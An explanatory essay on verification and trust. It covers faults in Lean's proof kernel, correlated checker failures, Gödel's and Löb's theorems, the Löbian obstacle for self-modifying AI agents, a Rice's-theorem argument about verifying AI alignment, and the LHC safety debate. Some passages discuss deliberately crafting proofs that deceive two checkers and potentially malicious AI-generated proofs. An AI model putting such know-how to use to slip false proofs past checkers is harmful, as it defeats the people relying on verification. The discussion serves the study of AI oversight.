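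Lean Kernel Arena adds tests for newly found faults. Its *Test "nested-unused-param"* is based on the Collatz file, and its *Test "rec-missing-ih"* is based on the fault in stored equalities. Both pages show that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, from early 2026, wrongly accepts the test files. The March search therefore probably missed at least two faults in Lean's kernel, so its clean result was weaker evidence than it may have seemed.

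Another test, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, catches checkers that accidentally validate a file against itself. A file of Lean proofs includes rules for computing with the types it defines. A correct checker derives each rule from the type's definition and compares the result with the file's rule. The test includes a false rule for the natural numbers. A checker that compares the file's rule with a copy of itself would accept any rule, including this one, because the two always match.

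Because the tests are public, authors can adjust their checkers until they pass. A perfect score shows that a checker handles known faults, but it is weaker evidence that the checker handles others.

### Multiplying one in a thousand

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given bad proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

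In general, though, the chance that both checkers fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. If the first accepts one bad proof in 1,000 and the second accepts a tenth of those, both fail on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than if their failures were independent. If the second checker is a copy of the first, the chance stays at one in 1,000.

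Real checkers are somewhere in between. Some share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a program that began as a copy of nanoda. Its *Checker "kiota"* describes a different checker as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that its author had shared code in mind. Other checkers share a design. The checker in Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is written in Lean, and it had the Collatz fault because its treatment of inductive types followed the official kernel's. It probably did not have the fault that let people extract data from proofs, which the official kernel shared with nanoda. Nobody could have predicted from the languages or the authors which pair of checkers would fail together.

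Programmers who share no code can still make the same mistake in the same difficult place. Nine of the arena's 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. Counting close variants as one program leaves seven, and four of those accept the same file. If each program's errors had fallen on files at random, the chance of any four accepting the same file would have been less than half of one per cent, by a rough calculation from the published results. The file tests how a checker derives computation rules for nested types, which is evidently easy to get wrong.

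*Trust*, a chapter of an online guide to Lean type checking, explains that someone who runs several checkers is trusting that they don't all share a fault. Lean's documentation for comparator similarly lists the correctness of the official kernel as an assumption, and says that switching on nanoda weakens this to the assumption that at least one of the two kernels is correct. In August, even that weaker assumption was false until the developers fixed a fault that both kernels shared.

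Multiplying the error rates is even less reliable when somebody is searching for a false proof that both checkers will accept. The rate of one in a thousand describes bad proofs that turn up by chance, such as honest mistakes. A person who wants to deceive both checkers can look for a fault in each and then write one file that exploits both. If each fault takes a week to find, the search takes about two weeks, so the second checker makes deception about twice as hard, rather than a thousand times harder as the multiplication suggests.

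Both faults have to be exploited in one file, which was easy in July because the place that Lean failed to check could hold almost anything, including an expression chosen to suit nanoda's weakness. The faults also have to be unpatched at the same time, so keeping both checkers up to date would have stopped the Collatz file. But AI models have made each search much easier. Lean's developers say that exploiting the three faults from OpenAI took deliberately constructed input, which an ordinary user would be very unlikely to write by accident. For someone checking their own honest work, one in a thousand is probably far too pessimistic.

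### Scrutiny by a community

The Collatz file would probably not have surprised De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who criticized verification in 1979. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a social process in which mathematicians read a proof, explain it to colleagues, find other proofs and use the result in their own work, and errors tend to surface along the way. Formal proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so De Millo and colleagues thought such proofs could never earn trust this way.

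The Collatz case partly supports them. Two programs accepted the file, and people found within three days that it was wrong. But they had an unusually good reason to look, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention and most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true. NORAD's staff similarly had reasons to doubt an attack in October 1960. A false lemma in the middle of a proof about braking software would not surprise anyone, and perhaps nobody would read it.

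Ordinary mathematical scrutiny also misses many errors. Bernstein's *Proof errors* is a running list of mistakes in published proofs, kept partly to correct the impression that such mistakes no longer happen. An entry from October 2026 records counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest collective projects in mathematics. Those claims had been through the kind of process that De Millo and colleagues described.

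They seem to have been right that trust depends on a community, but they expected that community to examine proofs, when it needs to examine the proof checker. Nobody needs to read the seven million steps of Cohn's second VIPER proof if enough people have read, attacked and rewritten the program that checked them. A checker's kernel is short enough to study, many people use it, and each repair benefits every proof that someone rechecks afterwards. In 2026 AI models joined this scrutiny and did much of it.

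It is less clear whether people will keep catching what the checkers miss. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on this between its two authors. One expects that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The other thinks the users will find the flaw sooner. Both expect more faults in Lean.

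### Where people stop

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how much checking is enough for different purposes. For everyday work, it recommends looking for the blue check marks. A more careful user can ask Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals unfinished proofs and any added assumptions. In a Lean forum, Jason Rute (2025) warned people who claim to have solved open problems with AI that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The next step is to recheck the stored proofs with the kernel. Comparator with a separate checker is the "gold standard", but the guide describes it as necessary only in high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes or proofs from an unaligned AI.

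How far people check a proof therefore depends mostly on their opinion of its author. That seems reasonable, since honest authors are unlikely to trigger these faults by accident. But people make this judgement about authors, whether human or AI, outside the proof checker. The guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, so the number of proofs in that category is presumably growing quickly.

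The guide lists five assumptions that remain even after the strictest check. The sandbox has to be secure, comparator has to pass the right files to the right programs, and the checkers must not all share a fault. The theorem also has to mean what its readers think it means, which somebody has to judge by reading the statement and its definitions. Finally, Lean's logic has to be sound.

Researchers can also prove a checker correct. Harrison's slides mention versions of HOL Light and another prover, Milawa, that researchers had verified down to machine code, and Carneiro hopes eventually to do something similar for Lean's kernel. But some program has to check that proof too. If that program is Lean, a fault that makes it accept false proofs could also make it accept a false proof that it has no such fault. Using an unrelated proof checker avoids this circularity, but both checkers still run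 on hardware that someone has to trust. *Trust* mentions cosmic rays and magnets near the hard drive, though most users are content to stop checking well before that point.

More checkers would not help show that Lean's logic is sound, because they all implement that same logic. If the logic contained a contradiction, every correct checker would accept the resulting proof of False.

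## Arithmetic and its own consistency: what Gödel's and Löb's theorems add

Someone who doubts Lean's logic has to find support for it outside Lean's checkers. Lewis Carroll explained in 1895 why adding the missing support to the logic as another axiom fails for rules of inference. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that it also fails for consistency.

### The Tortoise and the notebook

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagines Achilles trying to make a tortoise accept one step from Euclid:

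- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles asks it to grant the conditional, and the Tortoise agrees once he has written it down as premise C. The Tortoise then points out that getting from A, B and C to Z requires another conditional, D. It grants D, then asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

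Every premise that Achilles adds is true, but none of them helps, because each is just another statement and the Tortoise refuses to infer one statement from others. According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something". The same distinction applies to proof checkers, where the kernel carries out each inference rule and giving it more theorems would not replace the rule.

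Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic. The dialogue doesn't show that modus ponens is unjustified, since no combination of true and false makes "A" and "A implies B" true and "B" false. But checking the combinations also takes inference, so the argument can persuade only someone who already infers.

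### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, which turned "this is a proof of that" into a relation between whole numbers. A theory T that contains enough arithmetic can therefore express "T proves A", written here as □A. The statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is then ¬□False.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). It requires that a mechanical procedure can recognise T's axioms, and that T includes addition, multiplication and a limited form of induction. The formula □ also has to behave like provability in three respects:

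- P1: If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, meets these conditions. So do ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise almost all their work, and the logics of Lean and Isabelle.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. The statement □A → A expresses T's reliability about A, meaning that if T proves A, then A is true. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. T can therefore prove that it is reliable about A only if it also proves A itself.

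Gödel's theorem follows in a few lines, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains:

1. Suppose that T proves ¬□False.
2. "Not X" is equivalent to "if X, then False", so T proves □False → False.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves False.
4. T is therefore inconsistent.

Löb's theorem has a short proof too. Gödel's method supplies, for any A, a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A). If T also proves □A → A, then it proves each of these:

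1. □S → (□□S → □A), from the choice of S, using P1 and P2
2. □S → □□S, by P3
3. □S → □A, from lines 1 and 2
4. □S → A, from line 3 and □A → A
5. S, from line 4 and the choice of S
6. □S, from line 5 by P1
7. A, from lines 4 and 6

The three conditions on □ matter, as a variant of provability devised by the logician J. Barkley Rosser shows. In this variant, a proof of A counts only if no proof of "not A" has a smaller code number. If T is consistent, exactly the same statements are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. Yet T can prove that False is not provable in Rosser's sense. "Not False" has a proof with some code number k, so a proof of False would count only if its code number were no larger than k, and T can check those numbers one by one. This leaves open whether there is a proof of False with a larger code number, which is what a doubter wants to know. Consistency in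 Rosser's sense is therefore another specification that is easier to satisfy than the requirement behind it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses, the theorem concerns only what can be derived in T. It doesn't rule out a conclusive argument from outside T that T is consistent, and such arguments exist for many theories.

### Why a self-proof would be worthless

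An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. So even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to trust the theory. By Gödel's theorem, any theory that meets the theorem's conditions and proves its own consistency is in fact inconsistent.

A consistent theory can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is the new theory, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA of PA's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But the new theory proves its own inconsistency, since any proof in PA is also a proof in the new theory.

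David Hilbert had hoped to prove strong theories consistent using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. ZFC contains that reasoning, so if it were enough to prove ZFC consistent, ZFC could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Consistency is therefore unusual among the things people check. A test of a compression program can be much simpler than the program, but any theory that proves ZFC consistent has to assume something that ZFC cannot prove, so the proof is unlikely to reassure someone who doubts ZFC.

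### Adding consistency as an axiom

People who trust T presumably also accept Con(T), and they can add it as an axiom. The result is a new theory with a consistency statement of its own, which they can add in turn:

T₀ = T

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ)

As *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes, Gödel's theorem makes each theory in this series strictly stronger than the one before. The series is an exact version of the regress of validation, since no theory in it proves its own consistency. Combining all the Tₙ into a single theory, T_ω, doesn't end the regress, because T_ω doesn't prove its own consistency either, and the series continues with T_ω + Con(T_ω).

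Alan Turing studied these series in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and found an apparent way out, which Walsh (2021) describes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. For any true statement that all whole numbers have some property that can be checked by calculation, there is a way to extend the series from PA to step ω + 1, just past the first infinite stage, so that the theory reached there proves the statement.

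The result depends on how one describes the theories. A simplified version of the trick uses Turing's own example, Fermat's last theorem. Describe a theory as "the axioms of PA and, if Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample, also the axiom 0 = 1". The theorem is true, so this describes exactly PA. But the consistency statement written with this description implies the theorem, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. Anyone who adds this statement to PA can therefore prove Fermat's last theorem almost immediately, but they would have to know the theorem already to know that the description fits PA. Turing saw this and wrote that his completeness theorem was "of no value".

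Solomon Feferman took the idea further in 1962. He replaced Con(T) with the stronger principle that whenever T proves a formula of a particular number, the formula is true of that number. He showed that some series of this kind reaches every truth of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler proofs and work out how long the series must be. A statement that begins with "for all" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there exists" needs at most ωⁿ + 1 steps. They regard the existence of such a limit as a negative result, because it means the number of steps can't measure how deep a truth is. What a series can prove depends heavily on how the series is described.

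So adding layers can lead to any arithmetical truth, but only if somebody chooses the right path, and these theorems provide no way to recognise that path without knowing where it leads.

In practice, mathematicians stop at theories they find natural. Walsh discusses some evidence that this choice is less arbitrary than it sounds. The theories people use fall into a single order of strength, although they come from different fields and some contradict one another. Beyond a certain strength, each theory also proves everything about the whole numbers that the weaker ones prove. This is coherentist support. Nobody has a precise definition of "natural", and Walsh allows that the pattern could be an illusion caused by a shortage of examples.

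### Consistency proofs and what they assume

Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a way of counting that continues past the whole numbers. After them comes ω, then ω + 1 and so on, and much later ω², ω^ω and ever taller towers of powers of ω. The first position after all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen assigned each proof in PA a position below ε₀, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower position. A single proof of a contradiction would therefore lead to an endless descent through these positions, which Gentzen had to assume is impossible.

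According to Walsh, nearly everyone accepts the rest of the proof as elementary in Hilbert's sense. Gödel's theorem implies that PA cannot prove the assumption about ε₀. Gentzen therefore replaced the assumption that PA is consistent with a different assumption, and whether this is progress depends on which one seems clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his assumption as acceptable even to mathematicians who reject much of set theory, so the proof offers some reassurance to people who share their doubts.

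John Harrison did something similar for a working proof checker. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to examine a model of its own kernel, which then had about 400 lines. Since the logic, HOL, cannot prove its own consistency, he proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that the whole of HOL is consistent.

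The axiom of infinity guarantees an infinite collection of basic objects. Without it, every type in HOL can be finite, and all the types fit inside any infinite set, which full HOL can supply. With the axiom of infinity, the set must be large enough to hold the whole numbers, all sets of whole numbers, all sets of those, and so on. HOL can't prove that such a set exists, so the extra axiom provides one. Harrison points out that ordinary set theory already implies that sets this large exist.

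These results cover most of what Harrison was worried about, though they may seem to avoid the question. Almost all the implementation faults in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such a fault produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function may take a true-or-false input called x and always return a fixed value of another type, also called x. If someone then changes that other type to "true or false", a careless program will confuse the two variables, and the function will return its input instead of the fixed value. HOL Light has to detect this and rename one of them, and Harrison's model covered the code that does so.

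The model left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it only approximated some features of the programming language. Harrison also assumed that the compiler, operating system and hardware worked. HOL Light itself checked the proof, which made it circular in the same way as a proof by Lean about Lean's kernel. Harrison replied that a fault nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to appear in just this proof, and that Isabelle could recheck it with quite different code. That seems reasonable for an honest proof, though the faults that Lean and nanoda shared in 2026 suggest some caution about relying on a second checker. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) later reduced the assumption behind a fuller proof of this kind to a standard axiom about very large sets, but describe some such assumption as unavoidable.

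The logician Dan Willard weakened the theory until Gödel's theorem no longer applied. His *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) discusses theories that prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. Some of these can prove their own consistency if "proof" is restricted to a kind called a semantic tableau. Other theories can do so for ordinary proofs, but they don't even prove that every number has a successor. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) obtains a similar result for sets by a different construction.

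Each of Willard's theories contains an axiom stating that the theory is consistent, so its proof of its own consistency is trivial. Showing that the axiom does not itself introduce a contradiction is harder, and Willard does that in ordinary mathematics, outside the theories. His theories are real exceptions to the claim that no theory proves its own consistency, but their self-proofs are still worthless as evidence that they are consistent.

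### Agents that have to trust their successors

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build other AI systems. Their paper, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", considers an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, to trust its successors, such an agent would have to prove that the conclusions they reach will be true.

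Suppose that the agent reasons in a theory T, and its successor will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. The agent can establish this much by reading the successor's code. To conclude that b will be safe, it also needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe

for actions that it can't list in advance. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions that T already proves to be safe. The agent would have to examine every action itself, and there would be little point in building a successor.

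The agent could instead reason in a stronger theory, T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, and give its successor only T. But the successor then has to give its own successor something weaker. An agent that starts with ten such principles stacked on T can approve ten generations. Each generation loses one principle, the reverse of Turing's series, so the agents get weaker when the aim was probably to build better ones.

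Critics have asked how much this matters. In an online discussion, one critic suggested requiring a proof that each modification is safe. A defender replied that the research started with this idea, since the obstacle arises when an agent tries to find such a proof for a successor that will reason for itself. Critics also pointed out that people routinely prove things about programs despite such theorems.

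The obstacle affects agents that accept only proof in their own theory. But human mathematicians trust PA without having proved its reliability in PA, and they would let a colleague rely on it. An AI system could perhaps do the same, but its trust would then rest on something other than proof, and somebody would have to assess that. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies the related question of which properties of expected-utility maximisers will persist as they modify themselves.

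### A theory that escapes Gödel and a bridge that falls

The gap between a formal model and the real world is a separate problem from Gödel's theorem, which people sometimes cite as the reason nobody can prove that a real system is safe. The gap remains even where the theorem does not apply.

Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the theory of the real numbers, with addition, multiplication and order, is complete and decidable, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language and that a mechanical procedure determines which. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply because the theory cannot define which real numbers are whole numbers, and so cannot encode proofs.

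A simple bridge calculation fits within this theory. Consider a steel beam 10 metres long, supported at both ends, with a load of F newtons in the middle. If we ignore the beam's own weight, the greatest stress is

F × 10 / (4Z)

where Z depends on the shape and size of the beam's cross-section. With Z = 0.002 cubic metres, a load of 100,000 newtons produces a stress of 125 million pascals, and the steel yields at 250 million. Tarski's procedure can confirm that the stress stays below this limit for every load up to 100,000 newtons. But suppose that rust has reduced Z to 0.0009. The same load now produces about 278 million pascals, and the beam bends permanently. The theorem is still true, and the theory that proved it is complete and decidable, but nobody had measured the rust.

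None of the failures at Warsaw or Thule, or in VIPER, lean-zip or libcrux, involved Gödel's theorem either. Logics do sometimes contain mistakes, and Harrison mentions one in the rule for defining constants in early versions of HOL. A proof in another theory can help expose such a mistake, but no choice of theory would have revealed the rust. In slides for the same project, Harrison (2006) judged problems in specification and modelling more likely than prover faults that lead to false results.

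### Rice's theorem and the tower of supervisors

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) uses a different theorem to argue that the regress has no end for AI. According to this argument, a chain of AI systems in which each supervises the one before it can never produce an unconditional certificate of safety, however long the chain is.

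The argument starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose that an algorithm could recognise every safe program, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. Given any program X, write a new program that first runs X and then, if X halts, behaves like some program known to be safe. The new program is safe exactly if X halts, so the algorithm would also decide whether X halts, which is impossible. (If never answering counts as safe, the same argument works with an unsafe program in place of the safe one.)

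Gumbau Mezquita then proves that, for certain rules by which programs modify themselves, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. From this he infers that, under any such rule, no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe.

His own example contradicts that inference. In the example, "safe" means giving an answer for every input, and each modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. Only the current version's safety is hard to judge. His conclusion does hold under other modification rules. For instance, a modification might treat the program's answer to input 0 as the code of another program, and produce a version that responds only after that program halts. Whether anyone can predict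 the next version's safety depends on the modification rule, which a designer may be able to choose.

The theorem about towers has a similar weakness. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to judge everything a general AI system might do has to be a general-purpose program itself. But the theorem also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself in a way that can destroy its safety, and he gives no reason why a supervisor must. Engineers could leave it unchanged between reviews. Without this assumption, the theorem shows only that the supervisor at the top of a finite tower has no supervisor above it. The same is true of human inspectors, and it follows from the regress argument without Rice's theorem.

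Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that only observe a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs. It restates the familiar limit of testing and does not apply to a verifier that reads the code. The proof about lean-zip, for example, covers far more cases than anyone could test.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that approves a program only when it has a proof and otherwise refuses. Lean handles halting this way, normally accepting a recursive function only with a proof that the function terminates. Such a checker also refuses some programs that would have been fine. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar scheme, in which an AI system has to attach a proof of safety before acting, and objects that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is a real drawback, but it makes the system less useful rather than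 less safe.

In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by restricting AI systems to machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this only moves the problem elsewhere. He agrees that exhaustive search can in principle check a single finite system, though for a large system the search could take longer than the universe will last. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds in every finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that modifies itself might turn into any such structure.

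This answer works against someone who wants a certificate for every possible system, but a person who has to approve one system needs much less. The seL4 developers designed one kernel so that they could prove things about it, and they listed their assumptions. They did not solve the halting problem or search through every state of the kernel.

The theorems still matter for single programs. For example, a program could search through all the proofs in a theory T and do something dangerous if it finds a proof of False. If T is consistent, the program is safe, but T cannot prove this. Engineers would not design a braking system that way, but they cannot rule out that a program found by automatic search has some less obvious feature with the same effect. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that whether a particular system ever fails in the gap he describes is an empirical question. Whether people can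 design a highly capable AI system so that its safety is provable is also an open question, and Rice's theorem does not settle it.

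## The Large Hadron Collider: the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Someone who has to approve a particular system usually has an argument that it is safe, and needs to know how likely that argument is to be wrong. This question became unusually serious in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC accelerates protons and makes them collide, and some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth. CERN's physicists argued that this could not happen. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) replied that most of the remaining risk might lie in the chance that the physicists' argument was flawed.

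### The feared disasters

The official safety report, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, considers four hypothetical dangers:

- Vacuum bubbles: empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a collision might create a small region that is. The region would then expand and might destroy the whole universe.
- Magnetic monopoles: particles with a single magnetic pole might break up the protons and neutrons they met.
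- Strangelets: lumps of matter containing strange quarks, as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter, might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind.
- Black holes: a microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and grow.

Most of the dispute was about black holes, and the reasons for not worrying about them had changed several times. The legal scholar Johnson (2017) recounts the history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions in which gravity becomes strong at short distances. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s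 but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

The conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. As Johnson suggests, this could be a sign that the researchers were aiming for a particular result. But the same thing would happen if the conclusion were true and the early arguments for it were poor.

### Cosmic rays and dense stars

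Cosmic rays provide an argument for safety that does not depend on Hawking radiation. These fast particles from space constantly collide with the Earth, and some have far more energy than anything in the LHC. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at or above this energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors combined. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

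The argument from cosmic rays needs the environment assumption that cosmic-ray collisions resemble LHC collisions in every way that matters, which is false for some kinds of black hole. Protons in the LHC collide head-on, so whatever they produce may move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so the product keeps moving at close to the speed of light and may pass straight through the planet.

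Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore built an argument with several fallbacks:

1. Black holes made in the LHC would decay almost immediately. Hawking's calculation implies this, and so does a general principle of quantum theory, because a black hole made from quarks can turn back into ordinary particles.
2. If they were stable after all, most would carry an electric charge, because quarks do. The Earth and the Sun can stop charged black holes even at cosmic-ray speeds, so both would have collected them for billions of years with no visible effect.
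3. If they were stable and also lost their charge, their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do the Earth any harm.
4. If the distance is above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes on white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged ones. The black holes would then have destroyed the stars, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

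The ranges in the last two steps overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one of them. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most pessimistic value, such as the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. This protects against misjudging something in the model, but not against leaving something out of it.

For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues relied mainly on measurements from the American Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). These fitted a model in which colliding nuclei behave like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, where a strangelet would be very unlikely to form. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot. Ellis and colleagues said that the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for an initial test of the model. This was a good test, but it required turning the machine on.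 Johnson describes this as a general difficulty with experiments at the edge of knowledge, because assessing their risk may require the facts they are meant to discover.

### Who made the argument

CERN had presented its 2003 panel as independent, but Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that CERN never described the 2008 group that way. Johnson counts all five members of the 2008 group as physicists from CERN's theory division, though the title page of the group's report places one of them at an institute in Moscow. Mangano, a member of the group, co-wrote the paper on which its treatment of black holes relied. Disinterested experts would have been hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. In 2010 John Ellis, another member of the group, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

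The wording also became stronger from one document to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety report restated this as "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said the report provided "proof".

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues start with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

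P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a flaw in it is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that a catastrophe is very unlikely even if there is a flaw, again one in a thousand. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the explanation would almost certainly be a flaw in the argument rather than extraordinarily bad luck.

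The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. If the report had given a figure of 10 per cent, the same doubts would barely have changed it. But safety arguments about colliders produce extreme figures. According to Johnson, Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may well be the right answer within the model, but nobody can be that sure that the model is correct.

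### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The background theory has to be adequate (T), the model derived from it has to be adequate (M), and the calculations have to be correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for describing electrons in atoms. The formula treats calculation mistakes as independent of the rest, which seems reasonable for arithmetic errors.

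Ord and colleagues have actual error rates only for calculations. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a mistake can kill. People who assess risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one error per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a study of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal, which found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

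Small error rates add up over a long argument. An influential analysis for RHIC put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year and took about 30 steps to get there. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

which is more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

For models and theories, Ord and colleagues give historical examples instead of rates. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model did not account for how lithium-7 would react. The Thule software's omission of the moon was the same kind of error. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on how the planet conducts heat and did not include the heat from radioactive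 decay inside it. Better modelling could not have helped him, because nobody yet knew about this source of heat.

They also estimate P(¬A) directly from retractions. According to a statistical model, between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all biomedical journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious faults is presumably higher, because a paper is retracted only if someone notices the fault. They acknowledge that physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

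### The figures for the collider

Ord and colleagues then ask what the LHC's numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, P(X) has to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose that only one argument in 10,000 as good as CERN's contains a serious error. Then the chance of disaster given such an error has to be below

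1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.0015

or 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure this low without a substantial argument for it. They stress that the numbers are illustrative, but they could not find any plausible set that met the limit without further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, and they correctly predicted that the LHC would probably go ahead anyway.

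An error rate of one in 10,000 was a generous assumption, because the safety argument for RHIC had already turned out to contain an error. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

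Three years later Ellis and colleagues still inferred from the universe's continued existence that cosmic rays do not create vacuum bubbles. The argument from white dwarfs largely avoids the problem, since people would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

### When a second argument helps

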